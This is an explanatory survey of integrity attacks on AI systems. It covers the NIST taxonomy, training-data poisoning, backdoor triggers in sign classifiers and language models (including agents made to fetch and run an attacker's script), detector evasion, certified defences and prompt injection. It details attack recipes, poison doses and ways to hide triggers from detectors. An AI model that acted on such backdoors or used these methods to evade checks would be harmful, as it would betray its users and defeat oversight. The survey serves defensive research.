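# Integrity attacks on AI systems: data poisoning, adversarial road signs and prompt injection

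## Integrity, confidentiality and the points where an AI system takes in input

An integrity attack on an AI system is deliberate interference that makes the system produce outputs or take actions that serve the attacker instead of the system's purpose. The attacker often does not need to break into a computer, because it is enough to corrupt something that the system takes in and acts on. In data poisoning, the attacker plants misleading examples in the data from which the system learns. An attacker may also put stickers on a road sign so that a car's software misreads it; researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. In prompt injection, the attacker puts an instruction in a web page or an email for an AI assistant to read and carry out.

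### What the victim loses

Security engineers sort attacks by what the victim loses. Confidentiality fails when someone obtains information they have no right to, as when an assistant with access to a mailbox forwards private messages to a stranger. Integrity fails when an attacker changes the system's behaviour to serve their own ends, for example by getting a driving system to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Availability fails when an attacker stops other people from using the system, or from using it in time, as when a planted sentence makes a chatbot do a long, pointless task before it answers.

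*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks of all these sorts. The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published this taxonomy in March 2025. The report defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference with a system "to force it to misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce output that matches the attacker's objective. A classifier that is simply inaccurate doesn't meet this definition, because nobody has attacked it. NIST classifies making a model useless for everyone as an availability attack, because the attacker hasn't chosen how the output will be wrong.

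For systems built on language models, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes in integrity the correctness of retrieved documents, logs, stored memories and the commands a model passes to its tools, as well as the answer shown to the user.

The NIST report uses "privacy" where a security engineer would say "confidentiality". Vassilev and colleagues explain that their field customarily uses "privacy" for both theft of a model's inner workings and leaks of its training data. The distinction between the two words also matters technically, because cryptography can keep a company's data confidential throughout training, but the finished model may still reveal some of it to someone who asks the right questions. "Confidentiality attack" is the more exact name for an attack that obtains, by any route, information the attacker is not entitled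 to.

Attacks on integrity and confidentiality also require different abilities. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a paper on securing AI assistants that use tools, models an attacker who writes emails, files, web pages and tool replies. Writing these is enough to cause an unwanted payment, but to study confidentiality, the paper also has to let the attacker see some of the assistant's output, such as a message it sends.

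For AI that generates text or images, NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which users get around the restrictions a system's owner has placed on it. NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on November 9, with comments open until December 18. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and gives them a separate index.

### What a model is

A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It can be written as *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is an input, such as a photograph, and *θ* stands for all the weights. During training, a program runs the function on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. A road-sign classifier is trained this way on labeled photographs. The developers then fix *θ* and use the model on inputs that were not among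 its examples.

An attacker can change either *θ* or *x*. Data poisoning changes *θ* through the training examples. A sticker on a sign or an instruction in an email changes only *x*. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a certain pattern is present. It requires both poisoned examples to plant it and a later input to trigger it. Vassilev and colleagues note that, among the attacks on predictive models (such as classifiers) in the literature, only backdoors require both.

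A language model is a function of the same general kind. Its input is text, and its output is a prediction of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by adding a token to the text and predicting again. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and then on smaller sets of example answers and on people's judgments of which answer is better. The context is all the text and images the model receives for one response. An agent is a language model that uses tools to act. Software carries out the action the model selects, such as opening a web page or running code, then adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

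### Where input enters

**Training data** is the earliest point of input. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may call for 11 trillion tokens of text. No staff could read that much, so developers scrape it from the public web, where anyone with a website can write. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker who buys a listed domain controls what people who later download the dataset get from that address. Later stages of training use far less data, but it may come from many contributors. Developers who use such data assume that the pages haven't changed since they were listed, that the labels are correct, and that nobody wrote the text to influence their model. Many companies build on a model that someone else has trained, so they inherit these assumptions and also assume that the supplier is trustworthy.

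**Sensors** can be attacked once the model is in use. An attacker needs no account or password, because anyone who can stand in front of the camera or place something in its view can change its input. This has happened outside the laboratory, with crude methods. ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used to check applicants for unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, Vassilev and colleagues report. People wore masks, or showed the camera deepfakes or pictures of others. In a later case, according to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man used various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The service relied on the face in the picture being the applicant's. A system that reads road signs similarly relies on anything that looks like a sign being a real one, put there by the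 road authority.

Several people write the text in a language model's context. The developer writes the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that usually comes first, and the user writes a request. The context also includes the web pages, emails and files that the model needs for the task, whose authors may be strangers to both the developer and the user. All of this text reaches the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to this lack of separation between data and instructions. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form field meant for a name. Developers who don't separate the two are in effect assuming that the model won't treat data as instructions.

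**Stored documents and memory** also enter the context, but someone wrote them earlier, perhaps months earlier. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the context, so anyone who can add a file to the collection can write to the model's input. An agent writes its own memory, in the form of notes that it will read in a later session. If it took those notes from a hostile web page, the page's author has indirectly written to the memory. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent source code, treats the code that writes to memory like the code that assembles the prompt. In both places, the question is whether a text is safe to put among trusted instructions.

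Designers tend to be less cautious about stored documents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating web pages, uploads and emails as hostile, and contrasts them with collections that an organisation has vetted and controls access to. The distinction seems fair, but it makes security depend entirely on the vetting.

### Trusted input

The word "trusted" is praise in ordinary speech, but in security engineering it means that a system depends on something. *SoK* defines the trusted part of a system as the components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole, and lists among them the model's weights, the system prompt and the store of proprietary documents. Likewise, trusted input is input that a system acts on without independently checking where it came from or whether it is true, regardless of whether it deserves that trust.

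Researchers draw the line between trusted and untrusted parts of a system in different places. *SoK* leaves the user's input outside the trusted part. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, assumes that the user, the system prompt and the underlying model are trustworthy, but treats tools that connect to third parties as untrusted. I think the two papers differ mainly in who the attacker is. *Agent-Sentry* deals with indirect prompt injection, where the instruction sits in material that the model reads for its user, and there the user is often the victim. But a defence that assumes the model is trustworthy does not address a model that somebody poisoned in training.

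A system that trusts its input may be making any of three separate mistakes.

An AI system may be wrong about where an input came from. For example, an email may bear the name of a colleague who never sent it, or a web address may have a new owner.

An AI system may be wrong about whether a text is true even when it is right about who the text comes from, because that person may be lying or mistaken. Checks on origin don't help with this. In one defence that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the publisher of a dataset supplies a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data, so that anyone who downloads the data can tell whether it has changed since publication. This exposes a page that an attacker swapped later, but not one that was already false when the dataset was published.

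Or it may be wrong about whether the author has the authority to give orders. Suppose a real guest leaves an accurate review of a hotel and adds a line telling AI assistants to recommend the place above all others. The review is genuine and its facts are correct, but the guest has no right to instruct somebody else's assistant. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that every action of an agent must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. The paper allows users to delegate authority, so a user who says "follow this recipe" gives the recipe's author some authority, but only over the cooking. That exception is sensible, because people often want an assistant to act on what a document says, and a simple ban on instructions in documents would prevent this.

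The same paper treats integrity of judgment as a requirement separate from authority. In its example, an agent reviews a submitted paper. The submitter can compromise the review without giving the agent any command, by swaying its verdict with something irrelevant to the submission's quality.

### Methods and goals

It is tempting to file data poisoning and prompt injection under "integrity" and leave them there. NIST's index does not allow it. For generative AI, it lists the main methods under these goals:

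| Method | Availability | Integrity | Privacy | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | yes | yes | | |
| Backdoor poisoning | | yes | yes | |
| Indirect prompt injection | yes | yes | yes | |
| Prompt injection by the user | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The reason, according to Vassilev and colleagues, is that one technique can serve different goals. Planted text that makes an assistant summarise a source wrongly could, if worded differently, make it stop using its search tool or send a private file to a stranger. The report's web page says that NIST has flagged an unspecified error on the first page of the index, but the point does not depend on the index, because the body of the report also describes indirect injection against availability, integrity and privacy. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a thesis that uses its own classification,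 also finds that prompt injection falls into several categories at once.

Adversarial examples, which alter an input to change a model's prediction, are the exception. Making a model misread a stop sign, for example, does not leak any data, and the index for predictive AI lists such attacks only under integrity.

### What the attacker knows

Two attackers with the same access can differ greatly in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system fully, including its training data and the model's design. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study the case mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues also class adaptive attacks as white-box, because the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it.

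In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Even so, recent methods for fooling a classifier this way typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model, develop a white-box attack against it, and try the result on the real target, where it often still works. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of a model's architecture but not its weights.

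Actual attackers may use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, which sent 4,600 samples to human analysts because its image classifier could not label them with confidence. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among these samples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

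## How poisoned training data changes a model

An attacker who poisons training data does not set a model's weights. The developer sets them, by training, and the attacker can only influence the result through the examples. Poisoning is therefore a problem with two levels. Call the developer's clean examples *D* and the attacker's poisoned ones *P*. The developer can't tell them apart, and picks the weights that give the lowest loss *L* on all of them together:

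*θ̂*(*P*) = the *θ* that minimises *L*(*θ*; *D* ∪ *P*)

The attacker knows that the developer will do this, and picks the *P* that best serves some aim *A* once training is over:

choose *P* to maximise *A*(*θ̂*(*P*)), using at most *m* examples

*A* might be the share of test images that the model gets wrong, or the probability that a spam filter lets one particular email through. *P* affects *A* only through the training run, so the attacker has to train a model on a candidate *P* to measure its effect exactly.

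A simple classifier that sorts items by a single number shows the effect. It averages the training examples in class A and those in class B, then puts its threshold midway between the two averages. Ten examples of A average 2 and ten of B average 8, so the threshold is 5, and an item at 5.5 is classified as B. An attacker who wants that item classified as A adds two training examples at 14 with the label A. The twelve A examples now add up to 20 + 28 = 48, so their average is 4. The threshold moves to 6, and the item is classified as A.

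The attacker didn't change the item or any of the original twenty examples. But the two added As at 14 are far from the original As, which average 2, so a developer who plotted the data would probably notice them. Points at 5 would stand out less, but the attacker would need six of them to push the threshold past 5.5.

### What attackers aim for

The oldest attacks tried to make a model worse at everything. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. They trained it on only 100 images to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. They labelled a 7 as a 1, added it to the training data, and calculated how changing its pixels would affect the retrained classifier's error on other images. They changed the pixels slightly in the direction that raised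 this error most, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process until the error stopped rising. In the runs they show, that single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than an ordinary mislabelled digit did. The attacker had to know the training data and the algorithm, which Biggio and colleagues concede is generally unrealistic.

This kind of indiscriminate poisoning is an availability attack. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can usually detect it because the model's ordinary performance figures drop.

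**Targeted poisoning** changes the model's output on only a few chosen inputs, so its overall accuracy hardly changes. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by inserting several mislabelled examples that resemble the target. A related attack misleads the model about a whole subgroup of inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues cite an impossibility result for defences against it.

Often the attacker can't choose the labels. A company that trains a malware detector may accept files from anyone but label them with its own antivirus tools. In **clean-label poisoning**, the attacker alters only the examples, and each one keeps a label that a human checker would accept. One technique, feature collision, slightly changes a correctly labelled picture until the network represents it internally much like the target, the picture the attacker wants misclassified. Training on the altered picture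 then makes the network more likely to give the target the same label, which is wrong for the target. Another technique changes the pictures so that training on them moves the network's weights in a direction that makes it misclassify the target.

To plant a **backdoor**, the attacker adds the same pattern, called the trigger, to every poisoned example. The attacker can then add the trigger to any suitable input, without having to choose the inputs in advance. Clean-label backdoors also exist but typically need more poisoned examples.

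### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the backdoor attack on neural networks. In its scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a model, or downloads a trained one, and tests it on their own images before accepting it. The attacker, unlike most poisoners, controls the whole training process, but plants the backdoor by poisoning the training set.

The 2017 paper "BadNets" tested a poisoning attack on a network that reads handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. The researchers copied some of the training images, lit one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a wrong label. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The poisoned networks misread clean images at most 0.17 percentage points more often than the original network did. When the pixel was lit, they gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.91% of the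 time. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set.

Gu and colleagues then experimented with 8,612 photographs of American stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied training images of stop signs, added a picture the size of a Post-it note to each sign, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. They trained a separate network for each of three such pictures.

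| Network | Accuracy on clean signs, average | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not poisoned | 90.0% | 88.3% | |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

BadNets describes the poisoned networks' accuracy on clean images as comparable to the original network's, and on average it is. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell, especially in the network that used a bomb sticker as its trigger. A customer with an unpoisoned network for comparison might have noticed that drop.

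To check that the attack worked outside the dataset, the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Stickers can also fool an unpoisoned network, but the attacker has to find a pattern that works on that network. With a backdoor, the attacker can pick an inconspicuous sticker and train the network to respond to it.

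The last experiment tested whether the backdoor survives retraining. A customer downloads the backdoored American network and adapts it to Swedish signs, keeping the early layers that detect shapes and retraining the final ones on clean Swedish photographs. The adapted network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs, slightly better than one adapted from a network without the backdoor (72.7%). On signs with the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other adapted network.

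Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the American network that became active only when the trigger was present. When they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20, the adapted network's accuracy on stickered signs fell to 45.1%, and its accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

A test score is an average over the images in the test set. If a share *q* of them carry the trigger, then

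measured accuracy = (1 − *q*) × clean accuracy + *q* × accuracy with the trigger

The customer doesn't know about the yellow square, so *q* is zero or close to it. If one test image in 10,000 happened to have such a square, and the model got all of those wrong, the score would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. A larger test set of the same kind doesn't help, because the extra images lack the trigger too.

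Guessing the trigger is usually hopeless. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses a small language model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows more than 100 trillion three-token phrases.

### Filtering the training data

A developer who holds the training data can check it for poison before using it. Most filters rely on poisoned examples being unusual in some way. An early method removes any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added, but this does little against a backdoor, which is designed not to lower accuracy. Other methods use the network's internal representations of the examples. Activation clustering, for example, groups these representations, since the examples with a trigger may form a cluster of their own.

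Vassilev and colleagues report that such filters work better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large part of the data. An attacker can therefore poison less data, which weakens the attack somewhat but makes it less likely to be discovered. In tests on malware classifiers, clustering and a related statistical filter failed against clean-label backdoors.

Without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data, according to work that Vassilev and colleagues cite. A model learns "signs with a yellow square are speed limits" the same way it learns any other pattern in its training data. The same work gives a method for finding the poisoned examples if the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, but an attacker has good reason to make the backdoor weaker than that.

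Detectors can also mistake a clean model for a poisoned one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The teams found that models pick up accidental triggers from ordinary data, for instance by associating cows with grassy backgrounds. These triggers set off false alarms, and an attacker can potentially exploit them like planted ones.

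### Searching a finished model for its trigger

A developer without the training data can only examine the finished model. One approach is trigger inversion, in which a program searches for a small pattern that, added to many different inputs, makes the model give the same wrong answer. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in their programme's competitions, though it takes a lot of computation. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in the weights, is quicker but worked best on small models and significantly worse on large ones.

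Detectors that did well in competition sometimes did much worse on less reliable backdoors. In a round on language models, four teams' detectors separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly, but all the backdoors in that round worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then ran the same detectors on 12 models that included less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case the results were close to random guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, however, and in an earlier round on question answering, most detectors lost little accuracy on weaker backdoors.

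Language models are harder to search than classifiers. A sign classifier has few possible outputs, so the program can try each as the attacker's goal. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible responses from a language model grows exponentially with their length.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that avoids much of this search. Language models tend to memorise training text, so when the scanner prompts a poisoned model with the formatting marks that normally surround a conversation, the model tends to respond with fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then checks whether any fragment draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less varied, as a real trigger does. The scanner doesn't need the exact phrase, because part of a trigger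 is often enough to set off the backdoor. According to Khilar's review of the field, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives.

Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and that it needs access to the weights. Its first step can also fail if the trigger is a theme instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that step, but not the full scanner, on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. The model wrote freely 512 times, and only one of the texts had anything to do with the backdoor.

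Khilar looks for the trigger without running the model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, which leaves only what the additional training changed. It then measures how strongly that change acts on each token and compares the result with the same measurement for a few clean models trained from the same original. With the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. In the main test, on two small models, the method found a trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

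Khilar then attacked the method by adding its measure to the training loss as a penalty. This hid the trigger in all eight models tested. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on clean inputs did not change. Relying on this method, or probably on any published detector, would be unwise against an attacker who has read about it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how an attacker can build a digital signature check into a model so that only someone with the secret key can produce an input that triggers the backdoor. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) explains that a defender who can only query such a model has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from the clean version. This result holds under standard cryptographic assumptions. For defenders who can read the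 weights, the 2022 paper proves undetectability only for particular types of model.

Those attackers write to the model directly or control the randomness of its training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples can't get the same protection. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from 1,000 labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, a defender with 1,000 such examples can train a recogniser in the same way. If the trigger follows a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples, the attacker's training won't learn it either, so the backdoor won't work. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically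 hard.

However, the defender must already have labelled examples of the trigger. An investigation after an incident might supply them, but a customer inspecting a new model has none. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves against a secret.

### Further training on clean data

Training on clean examples can leave a backdoor in place, as the Swedish signs show. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the backdoor adds nothing to the loss, and training doesn't directly push the weights behind it to change. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models.

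Some methods remove a backdoor by deliberately damaging the model. Selective Amnesia, which Reese and colleagues describe, first retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels, so that it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor. Training on a small set of correctly labelled examples then restores the proper task. Other methods prune neurons that respond to the trigger. Pruning suits networks like those in *BadNets*, which had neurons dedicated to the trigger, but language models may not have such neurons.

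Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with a backdoor that switches the language of the output. They listed the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten that most strongly encode the output language. The overlap they report implies that three to six heads are on both lists. Removing the components that handle such a trigger could therefore damage the model's normal ability to use languages.

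The TrojAI programme scored backdoor removal methods by multiplying the fraction of the attack's success that they eliminate by the fraction of ordinary accuracy that remains. A method that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Selective Amnesia did well by this measure. But Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that the cleaned model has no backdoor left.

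### Guarantees from training on partitions

Unlike filters and searches, certified defences provide a proof that a given prediction will stay the same as long as the attacker has poisoned no more than a stated number of examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get such a proof by dividing the training set into *k* separate parts. A fixed function assigns each example to a part based only on its own content, so an attacker can't move other examples by adding new ones. The developer trains one small classifier on each part, and the classifiers' votes determine the prediction.

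A poisoned example goes into only one part of the training data, so it can corrupt only one classifier's vote. Suppose that 50 classifiers vote on a sign, with 33 votes for "stop", 12 for "speed limit" and 5 for "warning". Each corrupted classifier can move one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead of 21 by two. After ten such changes the count is 23 to 22, and the answer is still "stop". In general, the number of poisoned examples that are guaranteed not to change the answer is half the winner's lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. This guarantee holds for any kind of poison.

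These guarantees cover only a small number of changes, however. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that at least half of the test predictions would stay the same if up to nine training images were inserted or deleted. Their model was 70% accurate. On a set of 39,209 images of German road signs, the guarantee covered up to 20 images, and the model was 89% accurate. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

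With more partitions, there are more votes to corrupt, but each classifier learns from less data. With 100 partitions instead of 50, accuracy on the road signs fell to 56%, and the guarantee shrank to four images. If the attacker can change only labels, every classifier can learn from the full set of unlabelled images, and the road-sign guarantee rises to 176 labels at 96% accuracy.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger would not have fooled the model without poisoning. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs *n* clean examples to get a prediction right, a training set of *N* examples can withstand only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If this is true, partitioning with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor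 of the best possible defence.

Recent work has mostly refined the method or widened its use. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how much label poisoning each classifier can withstand, instead of counting its vote as lost after one bad label. With robust classifiers, this gives stronger guarantees from notably fewer partitions, but the exact calculation requires very wide networks. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts partitioning to graphs, where examples are linked and may depend on one another.

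*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the idea to text, with 20 language models voting on each token. In one experiment, the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, the human judgments of which answer is better, to make a one-billion-parameter model mention a chosen name. When the name was "Trump", the attack succeeded in 35.7% of cases against a single model and 1.49% against the 20 voting together. Poisoning on that scale almost certainly reaches every partition, so the voting helped well beyond what the proof covers. This defense requires running all 20 models to produce each token.

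## How much poisoned data is needed and how it gets in

The voting defence can guarantee a prediction against nine or twenty poisoned images. How useful that is depends on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs and how many they can get into the data. Language-model researchers used to state the number needed as a percentage of the training text. A typical 2024 experiment let the attacker control 0.1%.

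In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. For a large model, 250 documents is far less text than 0.1% of the training data. Developers commonly train a model on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, so if attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the data, the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

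### The 250-document experiment

The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. A model that learned from these documents would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during the main training run, without fine-tuning the model first.

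Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. If a model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*)

A model that is equally likely to pick any of 100 candidates for each token has a perplexity of 100. The team had each model continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is noticeably worse at that point.

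They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training data of four sizes of model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of data. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models. The attack failed in every combination with 100 documents. With 250, the increase in perplexity at the end of training was above 200 at every size.

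The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the usual amount of training data for each model size, and shows how many such documents would make up 0.1% of the data, the share previously assumed necessary.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
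| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

For the 600-million-parameter model trained on half the usual data, 6 billion tokens, the poisoned share was 0.007%. The poison still worked in the largest dataset, where it was over 40 times more diluted than in this smallest one.

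The timing fits this too. In Anthropic's published charts, models with 500 poisoned documents in their data began to produce gibberish between about 25% and 55% of the way through training, and models with 250 began between about 45% and 75%. In both cases, the models had read roughly 110 to 275 poisoned documents when the gibberish began.

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with another behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after three Latin words. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original training, using between 0.1% and 5% poisoned data. Again, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Putting many of them in the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

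Fine-tuning gave the same picture with smaller numbers. The team used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to get a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a curve to these results, with *n* for the size of the dataset and *β* for the number of poisoned examples:

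success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

On this curve, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit equally well, so the curve's exact form means little. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model's weights, had a much larger effect. Lowering it from the highest setting tested to the lowest raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

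### Why dilution doesn't help much

Clean text provides little training signal for unlearning a backdoor, whether it comes after the poisoned text or is mixed in with it. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this may offset the extra clean data they are trained on.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) works out a possible mechanism for a single artificial neuron trained on data in which a share *π* of the examples is poisoned. If the neuron can't learn new features, the trigger strength needed grows in proportion to *π*^(−1/2) as the share falls. If it can, the poisoned examples create a detector for the trigger, and the strength needed grows only as *π*^(−1/4). When the share is 10,000 times smaller, the trigger must therefore be 100 times as strong in the first case but only 10 times in the second. Learning features weakens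 the effect of dilution but doesn't remove it, so it is at best part of the explanation.

Diluting the poison with clean data protects against an attacker who just wants to make the model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on data with a share *ε* of corrupted text and measured their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law, roughly *C* × *ε*^*a*, with *C* and *a* depending on the model's size and how long it had trained. This kind of poisoning has no trigger to confine its effects to particular inputs, and the damage depends on the share of corrupted text.

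### More harmful behaviour

Making a model produce gibberish when it reads a trigger is an availability attack. Someone could put the trigger on a website to make poisoned language models useless whenever they read the page, which would be a nuisance but wouldn't give the attacker control of the models. Souly and colleagues leave open whether 250 documents would be enough to cause more harmful behaviour or to poison larger models.

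They also didn't show that the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. More training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. When they taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, 50 to 100 examples sharply cut the attack's success in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. But those examples directly countered the planted behaviour, so a developer would need to know what the backdoor does to write them.

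Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent that runs commands on its user's computer. They tested a much more harmful backdoor, meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website when it saw the trigger. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so this amounts to remote control of the machine.

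When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the backdoor survived three further stages of clean training, including reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". With this trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command in 50.9% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, those rates were only 1.8% and 10.5%. A file-path trigger is especially worrying because the victim's own files may contain it, whereas the attacker would have to plant the string of symbols where the agent reads.

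The wording of the poison made a large difference. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine repair, produced the 92.7%, while sample conversations that showed an assistant obeying the trigger produced 3.2%. Prose is also harder to spot than a transcript, which makes the more effective poison harder to filter out.

But 0.1% was roughly half a million documents in this experiment. The attack failed completely in all five runs with 250 documents. The documents were short, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held far less text than Souly and colleagues' 250. Even 2,500 documents, which held slightly more text than in the gibberish experiment, gave a success rate of at most 1.4% in 32 attempts. So 250 documents are not enough for this behaviour. It is hard to tell whether the number needed is still constant, only higher, because Hu and colleagues had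 one run for each of the lower doses and the results vary widely. With the rare string, 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in the 4-billion one.

*SilentCall* (2026) has better evidence on this point, though only for fine-tuning. It describes 161 attempts to plant a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-parameter agent. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of clean examples made no consistent difference. A harder behaviour therefore seems to need more poisoned examples, but the requirement is still an absolute number rather than a share of the data. The attacker can't simply keep adding them, because the backdoor stops being hidden if poisoned examples outnumber clean ones.

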